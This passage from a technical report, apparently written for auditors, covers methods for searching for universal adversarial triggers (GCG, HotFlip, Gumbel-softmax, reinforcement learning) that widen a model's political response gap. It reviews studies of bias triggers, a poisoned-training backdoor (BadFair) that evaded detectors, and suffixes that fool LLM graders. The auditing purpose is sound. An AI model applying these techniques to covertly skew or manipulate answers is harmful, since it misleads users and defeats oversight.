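where $y$ is a sampled answer and $s(y)$ is its score. The auditor samples several answers, has a judge score them, and changes the trigger so that the high-scoring answers become more probable. The score itself never needs a gradient. Geisler and colleagues used this approach, called REINFORCE, with two existing search algorithms. Against one defended model, it raised the success rate of attacks from 2% to 50%. For a cue gap, it would require several full answers to both prompts at every step. The gradient would also be the difference between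 two noisy estimates.

### The gradient of the gap

Let $e$ be the embedding of one trigger token. The same token appears in the cued and uncued prompts, so replacing it changes both scores. The gradient of the average gap is therefore the difference between two gradients:

$$\nabla_e G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\nabla_e\, s(t,c,x_i) - \nabla_e\, s(t,x_i)\big]$$

In a toy example, each embedding has two numbers. The gradient of the cued score is (0.5, 0.2) and the gradient of the uncued score is (0.4, -0.1), so the gradient of the gap is (0.1, 0.3). One candidate token would move the embedding by (1, 0) and another by (0, 1). Multiplying each move by a gradient, number by number, and adding the products gives the estimated change in the corresponding score or gap.

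| Move | Cued score | Uncued score | Cue gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| (0, 1) | +0.2 | -0.1 | +0.3 |

A search that maximises the cued score picks (1, 0), which moves both answers to the right and is mostly a stance shift. A search that maximises the gap picks (0, 1). So an ordinary trigger search with a right-wing target would be a poor way to look for amplification, even if every prompt contained a Republican cue.

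A third of the gain from the move (0, 1) comes from pushing the uncued answer to the left. An auditor who is interested mainly in what happens to Republican users can add a penalty for moving the uncued answer:

$$J(t) = G(t) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[s(t,x_i) - s(x_i)\big]^2$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find a trigger that affects both parties, the auditor includes prompts with Democratic cues, reverses the sign of their gaps and averages them with the other gaps. Nobody appears to have tested these objectives on a chat model, although each part is standard.

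### Token replacement and beam search

Gradient-based searches for triggers mostly build on a method that Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, developed for changing single characters in news articles so that a classifier would get the topic wrong. Applied to the cue gap, their rule replaces the current token with the one that has the highest estimated gain:

$$e_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{e' \in \mathcal{V}}\; (e' - e)^{\top}\,\nabla_e G$$

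$\mathcal{V}$ is the set of all token embeddings, $e' - e$ is the move from the current token to a candidate, and the multiplication works as in the toy example. Even with a vocabulary of only 49,152 tokens, measuring every single-token swap in a six-token trigger would take 294,912 runs of the model per prompt. The rule estimates the effect of every swap from one forward pass, which calculates the score, and one backward pass, which calculates the gradient.

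Wallace and colleagues made the rule universal by averaging the gradient over a batch of inputs. They started with a meaningless trigger, such as "the" repeated several times, and worked through its positions from left to right. At each position, they took the most promising replacements, for example the top 20, measured the actual loss for each and kept the best few versions of the trigger. Keeping several versions, which is called beam search, helps when a token is useful only in combination with a later one. In their experiments, a wider beam substantially improved the attacks on reading comprehension but made almost no difference for classifiers.

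Wallace and colleagues started their searches from random points and found triggers with similar losses, so a model may have many triggers that work about equally well. An auditor who finds one should not assume that its words are special.

The rule's main weakness is that the gradient describes tiny changes, while swapping one token for another is a large change. Jones and colleagues note that such estimates become less accurate with distance. They got better results by averaging gradients calculated at several randomly chosen tokens instead of using only the one at the current token.

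Gradients may not always be worth the effort. Arockiaraj and colleagues reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews almost as far with random sampling as with gradients (see the first section). Gradients helped more on negative reviews when the researchers also required readable phrases, lowering accuracy to 0.12, compared with 0.27 without gradients.

The estimates are probably less reliable for a gap than for a single score. The cued and uncued prompts are nearly identical, so their gradients will often be similar, and subtracting one from the other removes what they share but not their errors. In the toy example, an error of 0.1 in the first number of the cued gradient would change the estimated effect of (1, 0) on the cued score by a fifth, but it could double the estimated effect on the gap or reduce it to zero.

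### Greedy coordinate gradient

Greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, relies less on the accuracy of these estimates. Zou and colleagues introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They used it to find jailbreak suffixes, but the algorithm works with any loss that has a gradient. With the settings in the paper, each step is as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient at each of the suffix's 20 positions.
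2. List the 256 most promising replacements for each position, which gives 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Choose 512 of these swaps at random and measure the actual loss for each.
4. Make the swap with the lowest loss.

The researchers repeated this 500 times. The gradient only narrows the set of candidate tokens, so a poor estimate wastes some computation but does not determine the outcome.

AutoPrompt, an older method, is almost identical to GCG, except that it chooses one position in advance and considers swaps only there. Zou and colleagues compared the two by searching for inputs that would make a model write an exact string. With the same number of measurements per step, GCG succeeded for 88% of strings on the open model Vicuna-7B and AutoPrompt for 25%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded for 57% and AutoPrompt for 3%.

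To make a suffix universal, the researchers added up the gradients and losses across several prompts. They got better results by starting with one prompt and adding another only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. A cue gap has no natural threshold for success, so the auditor would have to set one, such as an increase of 0.20 over the gap without a trigger.

Zou and colleagues scale each prompt's gradient to a length of 1 before adding it to the others, so that no single prompt dominates. An auditor should instead subtract the gradients of the cued and uncued prompts first, then scale the difference. In the toy example, scaling first would give a difference of about (-0.04, 0.61) instead of (0.1, 0.3), and the move (1, 0) would appear to narrow the gap when it widens it.

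The most obvious drawback of GCG is that it takes a lot of compute, since it measures hundreds of candidates on every prompt at every step. It also makes the best of the 512 swaps even if the existing trigger was better, so the auditor has to save the best trigger found so far. And a trigger that works during the search may stop working when someone pastes it into a chat window, because the tokenizer may split the text differently. The auditor should therefore convert each candidate to text and back to tokens before measuring it.

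Exact measurement does not correct a bad objective. If the score rewards refusals in one prompt, a stronger optimiser will just find them sooner.

### Soft tokens and reinforcement learning

Soor and colleagues gave each position in the suffix a probability for every token in the vocabulary, then fed the model a blend of embeddings weighted by those probabilities instead of making discrete swaps during the search. A position might be 70% one token and 30% another. Blends can change gradually, so ordinary gradient methods can adjust the probabilities. At the end, they chose the most probable token at each position.

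The technique is called Gumbel-softmax relaxation, after the random noise it uses to imitate picking a single token:

$$P_{k,v} = \frac{\exp\big((W_{k,v} + g_{k,v})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{u}\exp\big((W_{k,u} + g_{k,u})/\tau\big)}$$

$W_{k,v}$ is the adjustable score of token $v$ at position $k$, and $g_{k,v}$ is the noise. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ brings the blend closer to a single token. In a search for a wider cue gap, the cued and uncued prompts should receive the same noise. Otherwise their triggers would differ slightly, and part of the measured gap would come from that difference.

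Soor and colleagues looked for suffixes that would make three small open models do worse on five classification tasks at once. On Qwen2-1.5B, the model used in the search, a four-token suffix reduced accuracy by 17 percentage points on film reviews, 28 on recognising paraphrases and 6 on everyday physical reasoning.

When this method fails, it is typically at the last step, when the searcher replaces each blend with its most probable token. No real token has the embedding of a blend, so a trigger that worked well when blended can lose its effect. Two methods of this general kind never succeeded on either model in Zou and colleagues' test with prescribed strings. Soor and colleagues lowered the temperature only from 1.0 to 0.9, which did little to push the blends towards single tokens.

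*Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning on the same three models and five tasks. It also keeps a probability for every token at each position, but samples real tokens, measures how much they harm the model's answers and makes the more harmful ones more likely in later samples. The search ran for 200 iterations of 32 prompts each. It needs the probabilities of the possible answers but no gradients from the model. With four tokens, accuracy on Qwen2-1.5B fell by 14 points on film reviews and 46 on paraphrases, but only 4 on physical reasoning.

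This method chooses the token at each position independently of the others, so it can learn that a word is useful in the third position, but not that it is useful there only after a particular second word. The reward is also noisy, and it would be even noisier for a cue gap.

Both papers report that their methods beat the search by Wallace and colleagues, but their results for that search differ. With four tokens on the paraphrase task, it reduced Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy by 3 points in one paper and 21 in the other. On physical reasoning, the reinforcement learning paper reports that the older method reduced accuracy by 16 points, compared with 4 for its own method. The results therefore don't establish which optimiser an auditor should prefer.

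Accuracy can also fall because a suffix makes the model give the same answer to almost every question. This is the most likely explanation for what happened when Soor and colleagues tried their suffixes on Phi-1.5, a model not used in the search. On four of the five tasks, it lost exactly the same accuracy with four, six and ten tokens. A trigger that had this effect on "agree" and "disagree" questions, with or without the cue, would reduce the cue gap to about zero, so a search for a wider gap would discard it. A trigger that had this effect only when the cue was present could still widen the gap, so the search questions need the same balance of left- and right-wing statements as the audit.

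### Searching without access to the weights

Many leading models are available only as a service, so an auditor can't compute their gradients. The simplest black-box method is random search, in which the auditor changes a token at random and keeps the change if it widens the gap. An evolutionary search keeps a group of triggers instead of one, combines parts of the best and makes random changes to the results.

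These methods can work well when the model makes a simple decision. In *FlipJev* (2026), a search limited to 5,000 candidates per dataset found universal suffixes that reversed the model's decision on 114 of 264 held-out documents (43%). A neutral note in the same place reversed none. A separate search for each document, with up to 2,000 queries each, reversed only 32%.

Noise is a greater danger when the auditor scores sampled answers. Suppose each stance score has a standard deviation of 0.10 and the search uses 20 questions. The average gap then has a standard deviation of about 0.03. If the auditor tests 5,000 triggers that have no effect, the best of them will, by chance, appear to widen the gap by about 0.12. Retesting the top 50 candidates with newly sampled answers would take another 2,000 queries and expose most of these false successes.

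A service that returns token probabilities avoids this sampling noise. It also allows the kind of gradient-free search used by Guo and colleagues, who built their strings one word at a time and kept those with the highest measured divergence.

The following table gives the estimated compute each method needs for a six-token trigger and 20 matched pairs (40 prompts). The numbers of candidates and steps come from the papers where possible.

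| Method | Access needed | Runs of the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token replacement with beam search | Weights and gradients | About 20,800 for each pass through the trigger |
| GCG | Weights and gradients | About 20,500 per step, or 10.2 million for 500 steps |
| Gumbel-softmax | Weights and gradients | 40 forward and 40 backward per step |
| Reinforcement learning | Answer probabilities | 8,000 for 200 iterations, if each tests one trigger |
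| Random search | Answers only | 200,000 for 5,000 triggers |

Reading the probabilities of "agree" and "disagree" takes one forward pass, while a free-text answer takes hundreds and then needs a judge to score it.

### Length, position and readability

A longer trigger gives the search more freedom, and it was more effective in the film review experiments by Wallace and colleagues. Later results are mixed. With Gumbel-softmax, on all five tasks, four tokens reduced Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy more than ten did. With reinforcement learning, ten tokens did better than four on film reviews and slightly worse on paraphrases. A longer trigger can also more easily spell out an instruction or overfit the search questions, so it makes sense to start with a few tokens and add more only if the effect on new questions improves.

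In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG at both the beginning and the end of the prompt on five open models, and the more effective position varied from model to model.

For a cue gap, the trigger's position relative to the cue also matters. In most language models, the internal representation of a token depends only on the tokens before it. A trigger placed after the cue can therefore be processed differently in the cued and uncued prompts. If the trigger comes before the cue, it is processed identically in both, and any interaction between the two has to arise at later tokens. Putting the cue at the start of the prompt and the trigger at the end also gives the trigger the same immediate neighbours in both prompts.

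Without further constraints, the result is often gibberish. To get readable text, a searcher can subtract a fluency penalty, usually the average negative log-probability of the trigger's tokens according to a language model:

$$F(t) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(t_k \mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

$K$ is the number of tokens. Arockiaraj and colleagues used a related measure, perplexity. It ranged up to 100,000, while the classifier's loss ranged from 0 to 5, so they multiplied perplexity by 0.00005 to keep it from dominating the objective. They also restricted the word order to common patterns such as adverb, adjective, noun.

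Soor and colleagues calculated their fluency penalty after choosing the most probable token at each position. No gradient passes through that choice, so the penalty, as described, could not have guided the search. This may be why their suffixes were incoherent.

Strict limits on which words can be swapped can also leave few successful attacks. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only swaps between words with similar meanings and the same part of speech, they could change the classifier's prediction on just 2% of the film reviews it had labelled correctly.

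Readable triggers are easier for an auditor to interpret and closer to what a user might type, but they are more likely to work because of their plain meaning. A fluency penalty therefore makes it more important to control which words the search may use.

### Banning political words

Searches tend to find the most obvious words. Eight of the nine universal suffixes in *FlipJev* contained a word for the negative answer, "no" or "false". Soor and colleagues prevented this by assigning zero probability to the answer words, non-English characters and control symbols. Deleting banned tokens from the list of candidates has the same effect in GCG or a random search.

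A search for political triggers should exclude "agree", "disagree" and their variants, as well as the names of parties, politicians and ideologies. Otherwise it may simply find another political cue. If the cued prompt identifies the user as a Republican, adding a Republican word to the trigger would move the uncued answer to the right as well and probably narrow the gap. A progressive word could widen it. For example, if a progressive word moves the uncued answer from -0.10 to -0.40, the cued answer might move only from 0.10 to 0.05, because the cued user has explicitly claimed to be a Republican. The gap would then grow from 0.20 to 0.45 because one prompt contains two conflicting cues and the other contains only one, not because the model has become more responsive to the user's politics.

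Searching with Republican and Democratic cues together makes this less likely, because the same progressive word would narrow the gap for Democratic users. The penalty for moving the uncued answer also helps. Neither measure excludes words such as "partisan" or "voter", which favour no party but may make the model pay more attention to the user's party. Words such as "audience" and "tailored" can act as instructions, so they belong on the list too.

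The ban should apply to the finished text as well as to individual tokens, since two harmless fragments can join to form a party's name. Guo and colleagues searched only the 5,000 most common words in Wikipedia, a list short enough for an auditor to check by hand. Even a careful check will miss some associations. For example, the name of the speaker's home state served as a political cue in the GPT-2 experiments by Liu and colleagues.

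## What searched triggers have done to bias and stance

No published study appears to have searched for a universal trigger that widens a political cue gap. The closest recent studies each lack part of that experiment. Törnberg and Schimmel tested party cues without a trigger. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes jailbreak prompts that make models write liberal or conservative summaries. The researchers wrote those prompts by hand and openly asked for a slant, so the prompts resemble persona instructions more than triggers.

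Other researchers have adapted the token search by Wallace and colleagues to change what models write about race, gender, sexual orientation and conspiracy theories. Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used GPT-2 or similar models. Those models lack instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so the size of the effects is a poor guide to current chatbots. The experiments do show which objectives widen the difference in how a model writes about two groups and which shift its writing about both in the same direction.

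### Pulling two groups apart

The closest precedent is *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation* (2020), in which Sheng, Chang and colleagues searched for triggers that made the smallest version of GPT-2 write more negatively about one group of people and more positively about another. They put the triggers in front of sentence openings such as "The woman was described as". They compared men with women, Black people with White people, and gay people with straight people.

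They scored the output by "regard", meaning how a text would affect most people's view of the person it describes. Regard differs from sentiment because an obituary can be sad and still show high regard.

The search needed example texts to aim for. The researchers took 117 negative, 93 neutral and 92 positive texts from an earlier dataset and inserted a mention of each group in turn. Let $Q_{\text{pos}}(t,d)$ be the total log-probability of the positive texts about group $d$ when the prompt starts with trigger $t$, and let $Q_{\text{neg}}(t,d)$ be the same for the negative texts. With the weights that worked best, the search maximised

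$$\big[Q_{\text{neg}}(t,d_1) + Q_{\text{pos}}(t,d_2)\big] - \big[Q_{\text{pos}}(t,d_1) + Q_{\text{neg}}(t,d_2)\big]$$

Here $d_1$ is the group that the model should describe more negatively, and $d_2$ is the other group. The same expression can be rearranged as

$$\big[Q_{\text{pos}}(t,d_2) - Q_{\text{neg}}(t,d_2)\big] - \big[Q_{\text{pos}}(t,d_1) - Q_{\text{neg}}(t,d_1)\big]$$

Each bracket now measures how strongly the model favours positive over negative text about one group. A trigger that favoured positive text equally for both groups would add the same amount to both brackets, so its score would not improve.

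This objective is almost what a political search needs. An auditor could replace $d_2$ with a Republican cue, $d_1$ with a Democratic one, and the positive and negative texts with right-wing and left-wing reference answers. The expression would then become a left-versus-right gap, and a plain stance shift would earn no reward.

Sheng and colleagues generated 1,000 texts for each group, with and without triggers. For all three pairs, one trigger widened GPT-2's existing gap and another reversed it. The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in charts. Triggers turned text about Black people negative more easily than text about White people, and this imbalance was larger than the one between gay and straight people. The researchers suspect that part of the difference reflects how biased the model already was.

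The classifier that scored regard was trained on the same dataset that supplied the target texts, so its scores might have reflected only a resemblance to those texts. To check this, the researchers had people label 2,400 of the generated texts. Average human and classifier scores correlated at 0.69 across the 24 combinations of group and trigger condition. The raters also found the triggered text about as grammatical as the rest, so the triggers probably did not work by garbling the output.

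The triggers did change the subject of the generated text. One trigger that favoured White people contained words connected with international affairs, and so did the text that followed it. "Terrorist" and "criminal" became frequent in text about Black people, and "diplomat" and "strong" in text about White people. GPT-2 may have written about international affairs this way without any trigger. If so, the trigger widened the gap by steering the model to a subject on which it was already more biased, and may not have changed how much race affected the model's text on any given subject. Asking fixed policy questions limits this problem, but a trigger could still steer an answer about taxes towards welfare or immigration.

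Two of the six bias-inducing triggers contained a word for one of the groups being compared. Wallace and colleagues had tested such a word on its own, but Sheng and colleagues report no similar control. The five sentence openings in their GPT-2 evaluation were among the ten used in the search, so that experiment does not show that the triggers work on new prompts.

These prompts also differ from political cues because they name the group the text is about, whereas a political cue describes the reader. A model might write insulting text about Republicans, or it might give Republican readers more conservative answers. Both are responses to party, but a trigger that strengthens one does not necessarily strengthen the other.

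### Bringing two groups together

Sheng and colleagues also searched for triggers that reduce bias. This second objective rewarded neutral and positive text about both groups and penalised negative text about both, but it had no term for the gap between the two groups.

Researchers tested a searched trigger on DialoGPT, a dialogue model with 355 million weights, by asking it what people with typically Black or typically White first names were known for. They used 16 names from each group to search for the trigger and the remaining 24 from each to test it. The average regard score was 0.30 for Black names and 0.37 for White names without the trigger, and 0.53 and 0.52 with it.

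The trigger raised regard by about 0.19 overall and changed the gap from 0.07 in favour of White names to 0.01 in favour of Black names. For names left out of the search, the gap similarly went from 0.08 in favour of White names to 0.02 in favour of Black names. Most of the effect is the overall rise in regard, which is equivalent to a stance shift. The gap may have closed simply because little negative text remained for the two groups to differ in.

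The evidence for the original gap is also weaker than the paper suggests. The researchers split the names into two random sets 100 times, and the resulting gaps had a standard deviation of 0.03. A gap of 0.07 is a little over two standard deviations from zero, but the paper gives a z-score of 22.7. The researchers most likely divided the standard deviation by the square root of 100, which is right for the average of all the random gaps but not for a single gap. The gap of 0.04 between male and female names, for which they report a z-score of 12.2, is only about 1.3 standard deviations from zero and could be due to chance.

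Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *ROBBIE*, tested bias-reducing triggers on the largest version of GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights). For each demographic group, they measured how often the model produced toxic or negative text. They then counted the groups whose rate might exceed the dataset's overall rate, allowing for sampling error.

| Dataset | Groups that may exceed the overall rate | Average rate of toxic or negative text |
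| --- | --- | --- |
| BOLD | 72.0% → 68.0% | 0.35% → 0.46% |
| ToxiGen | 71.4% → 57.1% | 11.9% → 17.2% |
| AdvPromptSet | 75.0% → 75.0% | 17.7% → 17.0% |
| Regard | 66.7% → 50.0% | 25.1% → 18.2% |
| HolisticBiasR | 66.8% → 61.1% | 18.5% → 20.1% |

Esiobu and colleagues write that the triggers reduced bias on all the datasets, but their figures show no change on AdvPromptSet. The percentages also imply that BOLD has 25 groups and Regard has six, so the improvement on each was one group. On ToxiGen, the count fell by two groups out of 14, while the average rate of toxic text rose by almost half. Some groups may have dropped below the overall rate only because the model wrote more toxic text about others. Human raters, however, found the triggered text less biased.

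Two of the five datasets, BOLD and HolisticBiasR, include political ideologies among their groups. The comparison of triggers pools these ideologies with religion, race and other categories, so it gives no separate political result. It also measures hostility towards people who hold an ideology, not the political position of an answer.

### Choosing a subject and choosing a side

Heidenreich and Williams (2021), in *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, tested whether triggers could control both what GPT-2 writes about and which side it takes. Their subjects were vaccine safety, human-caused climate change, the claim that the Earth is flat, and PizzaGate, a debunked conspiracy theory. For each subject, they prepared target sentences that supported a claim, others that opposed it, and a mixture of the two.

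They found 50 triggers for each of the 12 combinations and generated 20 texts from each, for 12,000 texts in all. The trigger was the whole prompt, so the experiment did not test whether a trigger would work when placed before different questions. The table shows how often the texts were about the intended subject. Each range covers the three sets of target sentences.

| Subject | Average over 50 triggers | Best trigger |
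| --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine safety | 83–88% | 100% |
| Climate change | 73–86% | 100% |
| PizzaGate | 17–50% | 50–95% |
| Flat Earth | 6–19% | 55–75% |

The researchers used the same 20 texts to pick each best trigger and to score it, so the figures in the last column are probably somewhat too high.

Controlling which side the text took was much harder. Text about climate change mostly accepted that humans cause it, and text about vaccines leaned against vaccination, whichever side the target sentences took. Choosing target sentences from the other side only weakened these tendencies. In one case, the best trigger from a search aimed at climate denial produced more text accepting climate change than the best trigger from a search aimed at acceptance. For PizzaGate and the flat Earth, the target sentences had more influence on the side taken, but so few of the generated texts were on topic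 that the evidence is weak.

The objective probably explains much of this. It rewarded triggers for making the target sentences more likely, and most words in a sentence about climate change would fit either side, so a trigger can get most of the reward by bringing up the climate. Sheng and colleagues subtracted the log-probability of texts with the opposite regard, which removes much of the reward for shared words, and their preliminary tests suggested that this strengthened the effect.

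None of the prompts included information about a reader, so at best these results show a stance shift. They also suggest that a search could find tokens that make an answer more political without letting the searcher control the answer's political direction.

### Widening a gap through tampered training

*BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) reports some of the largest gaps, but its method requires an attacker to tamper with the training data. In the paper's main example, a classifier labels online comments as toxic or harmless. The attacker wants it to label toxic comments about Jewish people as harmless, but only when a trigger is present.

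The attacker first adds the trigger to some comments about Jewish people and labels them harmless. This alone does not create a large accuracy gap between groups, because the classifier learns to label almost any comment with the trigger harmless, whichever group it is about. So the attacker also adds the trigger to comments about another group and leaves their labels unchanged. The classifier's accuracy on triggered comments then differs by 25.6 percentage points between the two groups.

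In the last step, the attacker improves the trigger by a gradient search on a stand-in model. The search minimises

$$L_{\text{target}} + \lambda L_{\text{other}}$$

The first term is the loss for giving the target group's comments the attacker's chosen label, and the second is the loss for giving the other group's comments their correct labels. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. As in the experiment on GPT-2, the search looks for tokens that affect two groups differently. The attacker then repeats the tampering with the improved trigger. The accuracy gap rose to 45.5 points, compared with 3.15 for the same classifier when no trigger was present. The gap was 21.0 points with a one-token trigger and 52.3 with five tokens.

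In this report's terms, that is amplification of about 42 points, nearly 20 of which come from the search. But the classifier had learned during training to respond to the trigger differently for each group. An ordinary backdoor, which treats all groups alike, produced a gap of only 0.42 points. The result shows that a short string can control a large difference between groups in a tampered model, but not whether an untampered model has the same kind of weakness.

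Xue and colleagues tested two existing detectors, which look for strings that change the classifier's answers for everybody. The detectors correctly sorted models with conventional backdoors from clean ones 94% to 99% of the time, but with BadFair their accuracy fell to 54% and 58%, close to guessing. One detector reached 70% after the researchers modified it to search for triggers separately for each group, although they tested only 20 models. An auditor who averages over all users could likewise miss a trigger that affects only Republicans.

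### Results from instruction-tuned models

Tokens found by search can also shift the judgements of more recent models. *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades* (2024) reports three suffixes that made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give essays higher marks, including on essay questions and prompt wordings not used in the search. On several other models, one of these suffixes consistently raised the marks of essays that already scored high, but lowered the marks of some weak essays.

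The search optimized only for higher marks, yet on those models it could also widen the difference in marks between strong and weak essays. Essay marks are very different from political positions, but a trigger found by searching for right-wing answers might likewise widen the cue gap by accident, so the gap is worth measuring even for triggers from an ordinary search.

The most relevant experiment on political behaviour in instruction-tuned models changes how a model picks its words instead of adding tokens to the prompt. In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino (2026) build on BLOOM, an automated auditing system. An auditing model invents scenarios, plays the user for a few turns and rates how clearly the target model shows some unwanted behaviour. Skapars and Manino define political bias as taking a clear side on a contested partisan topic.

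Their method, LogitTilt, calculates each next-token probability twice, once for the ordinary conversation $x$ and once with an added instruction $e$ to show the behaviour. In simplified form, the score for token $v$ is

$$z_v = \log p(v \mid x) + \beta \log p(v \mid e, x)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the instruction, and the software turns the scores back into probabilities before picking a token. Suppose a neutral word has an ordinary probability of 0.40 and a partisan word 0.10, and the instruction changes these to 0.05 and 0.60. With $\beta = 1$, the products are 0.02 and 0.06, so the partisan word becomes three times as likely as the neutral one instead of a quarter as likely. The method excludes any token whose ordinary probability is below 1 in 10,000, so the instruction cannot force in words the model would almost never use.

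Skapars and Manino tested four small chat models in 100 political scenarios. The baseline already scored high because it made eight attempts at each scenario and kept one, favouring the more partisan ones. Tilting raised the average rating from 84.3% to 98.6% for Qwen3.5-4B, from 79.6% to 95.2% for Phi-4-mini and from 90.6% to 96.8% for Llama-3.2-3B. Gemma-4-E4B's rating fell slightly, from 74.5% to 73.7%. When the auditing model also revised its messages after each attempt, Gemma reached 80.4% and the others at least 98.6%.

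In a separate test with a single reply, ordinary sampling gave much lower ratings of 28% for Qwen and 27% for Gemma. Matching one tilted reply took the best of 63 ordinary replies from Qwen and 491 from Gemma. The unmodified models could therefore already produce partisan replies, and tilting produced them in fewer attempts.

The ratings do not record which side a model took. A model that sided with Democrats in every conversation would score 100% for political bias and have a cue gap of zero. The researchers also did not compare users of different parties, so the results do not show amplification or a stance shift in a known direction.

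They did, however, run two token searches for comparison, on Qwen and Gemma, with political bias as one of three target behaviours. The searches, which added text to the auditing model's messages, mostly did no better than repeated sampling with the same compute. The paper gives exact figures only for a different behaviour, encouraging self-harm, on Qwen. The two searches reached 31.7% and 33.5%, compared with 23.5% for a single ordinary attempt and 51.0% for repeated sampling.

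This is discouraging for anyone hoping to find political triggers in current models, but the test was weak. The searches measured at most nine candidates per step, whereas GCG measures 512. They also looked for a new string for each conversation, so they tested neither a universal trigger nor an objective that compares users.

An auditor could adapt tilting to the cue gap by contrasting the cued prompt with the uncued one:

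$$z_v = \log p(v \mid c, x) + \beta\big[\log p(v \mid c, x) - \log p(v \mid x)\big]$$

On an agree-or-disagree question, the formula multiplies the gap in log-odds between the cued and uncued answers by $1 + \beta$. If the cued score is 0.10 and the uncued score is -0.10, setting $\beta$ to 1 moves the cued score to about 0.29 and widens the gap from 0.20 to 0.39. The tilted answers would give the auditor examples of amplification in ordinary prose, which could help in testing a judge. But the formula widens any nonzero gap, so widening the gap would not show that a trigger exists.

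In *The Amplifying Mirror*, researchers made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct more partisan by changing its internal activity, then examined its output on 150 prompts about contested issues. Some answers reversed their policy conclusion, while others kept the content but adopted one party's vocabulary and emotional tone. The model also attributed invented quotations to real politicians and organisations. A stance score would register the reversals but could miss the other changes, especially an invented quotation in an answer whose overall position had barely moved. Despite the title, the experiment strengthened partisan output in general and did not compare cued and uncued prompts.

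The last column of the following table treats regard, accuracy and essay marks as counterparts of the stance score.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured | Instruction-tuned model? | Stance shift or amplification? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sheng and colleagues, bias-inducing triggers | Searched tokens and the group in the prompt | Regard for each group | No | Amplification between groups, partly through a change of subject |
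| Sheng and colleagues, bias-reducing triggers | Searched tokens and first names | Regard for each group | No | Mostly a shift, with a narrower gap |
| Heidenreich and Williams | Searched tokens and the side of the target sentences | Subject and side of the text | No | Weak stance shift |
| Esiobu and colleagues | Searched tokens and the group in the prompt | Toxic or negative text about each group | No | Mixed shifts, with fewer groups standing out on four of five datasets |
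| Xue and colleagues | Training data, searched tokens and the group in the comment | Accuracy for each group | No | Amplification, in tampered classifiers |
| *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades* | Searched tokens | Essay marks | Yes | Shift, with some widening between strong and weak essays |
| Skapars and Manino | Output probabilities and the auditing model's messages | Whether the model took a political side | Yes | Neither, because the ratings have no direction and the prompts no matched cues |
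| *The Amplifying Mirror* | Internal activity | Partisan content and style | Yes | Stance shift |

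## Checking that a trigger is universal and its effect political

A search selects a trigger because it scored well on particular questions, with a particular cue and model. An auditor has to show that the trigger also widens the cue gap on questions not used in the search before calling it universal. To call its effect political, the auditor has to rule out nonpolitical explanations, such as the trigger making the model agree more often, refuse more often or write less coherently.

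### The best of many candidates

The score from the search itself is poor evidence, because it is partly luck, as in the earlier example of black-box search. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, show how to calculate the size of this effect. Suppose that $K$ independent candidates have no true effect and that each measured amplification has a standard error of $e$. On average, the best of them will have a measured amplification of

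$$E[A_{\max}] = e\,\kappa_K$$

Here $\kappa_K$ is the expected value of the largest of $K$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for 16 and about 3.24 for 1,000. With a standard error of 0.05, the best of 1,000 useless triggers will appear to have an amplification of about 0.16, and in one search out of 20 it will appear to have one above 0.19.

Choosing the trigger with the highest measured amplification overstates its effect even when some triggers do work. If the true amplifications vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as the measurement error, the best of 1,000 triggers will have a measured amplification of about 0.23, and only half of that will be real.

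Reading token probabilities cannot remove the luck that comes from the choice of questions. A trigger may happen to suit the 16 questions used in the search and have no effect on others. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better on a small set of questions. When the set had 16 questions, the final score on it was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

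The formula overstates the bias when candidates are similar, as in GCG, where all the candidates at each step are one swap away from the same trigger. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, estimated the bias from their data instead. They compared 36 prompts, most written by automated search, that told a language model how to recognise toxic comments and were meant to raise accuracy for whichever identity group had the lowest. They resampled the test comments 4,000 times, subtracted each prompt's measured gain so that no prompt had a real advantage, and recorded the largest remaining gain each time. These largest gains averaged 2.7 points by chance alone, more than the 1.9 points measured for the best prompt.

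Fresh questions remove the selection bias if the auditor uses them only once. Picking the best of ten finalists that have no effect, on a fresh set with the same standard error, would again produce an apparent amplification of about 0.08. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends separate data for choosing a prompt and for reporting how well it works. A trigger search needs three sets of questions: one for the search, one for choosing among the finalists, and one for a single final test.

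The final set also has to be large enough. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. For a cue gap, suppose that noise and real differences between questions each contribute a standard deviation of 0.20 to the amplification on a single question. A test with 100 questions then has a margin of error of about 0.06, which is small enough to distinguish an amplification of 0.10 from zero.

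### New questions and new topics

The easiest test uses new questions on the same topics as the search. A trigger that fails this test has overfitted, and the auditor can stop testing it.

Some triggers do pass tests of this kind. Meade, Patel and Reddy searched for triggers on 25 requests and tested them on others in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), the journal version of the study of refusal-stopping suffixes mentioned in the first section. On four chat models, the triggers worked better on 25 new requests from the same dataset than on the original 25. They also worked on three collections from other sources, and less well on a fourth. The researchers caution that their requests were all of similar length and many were similar in style, so the new ones may not have been very different from the old.

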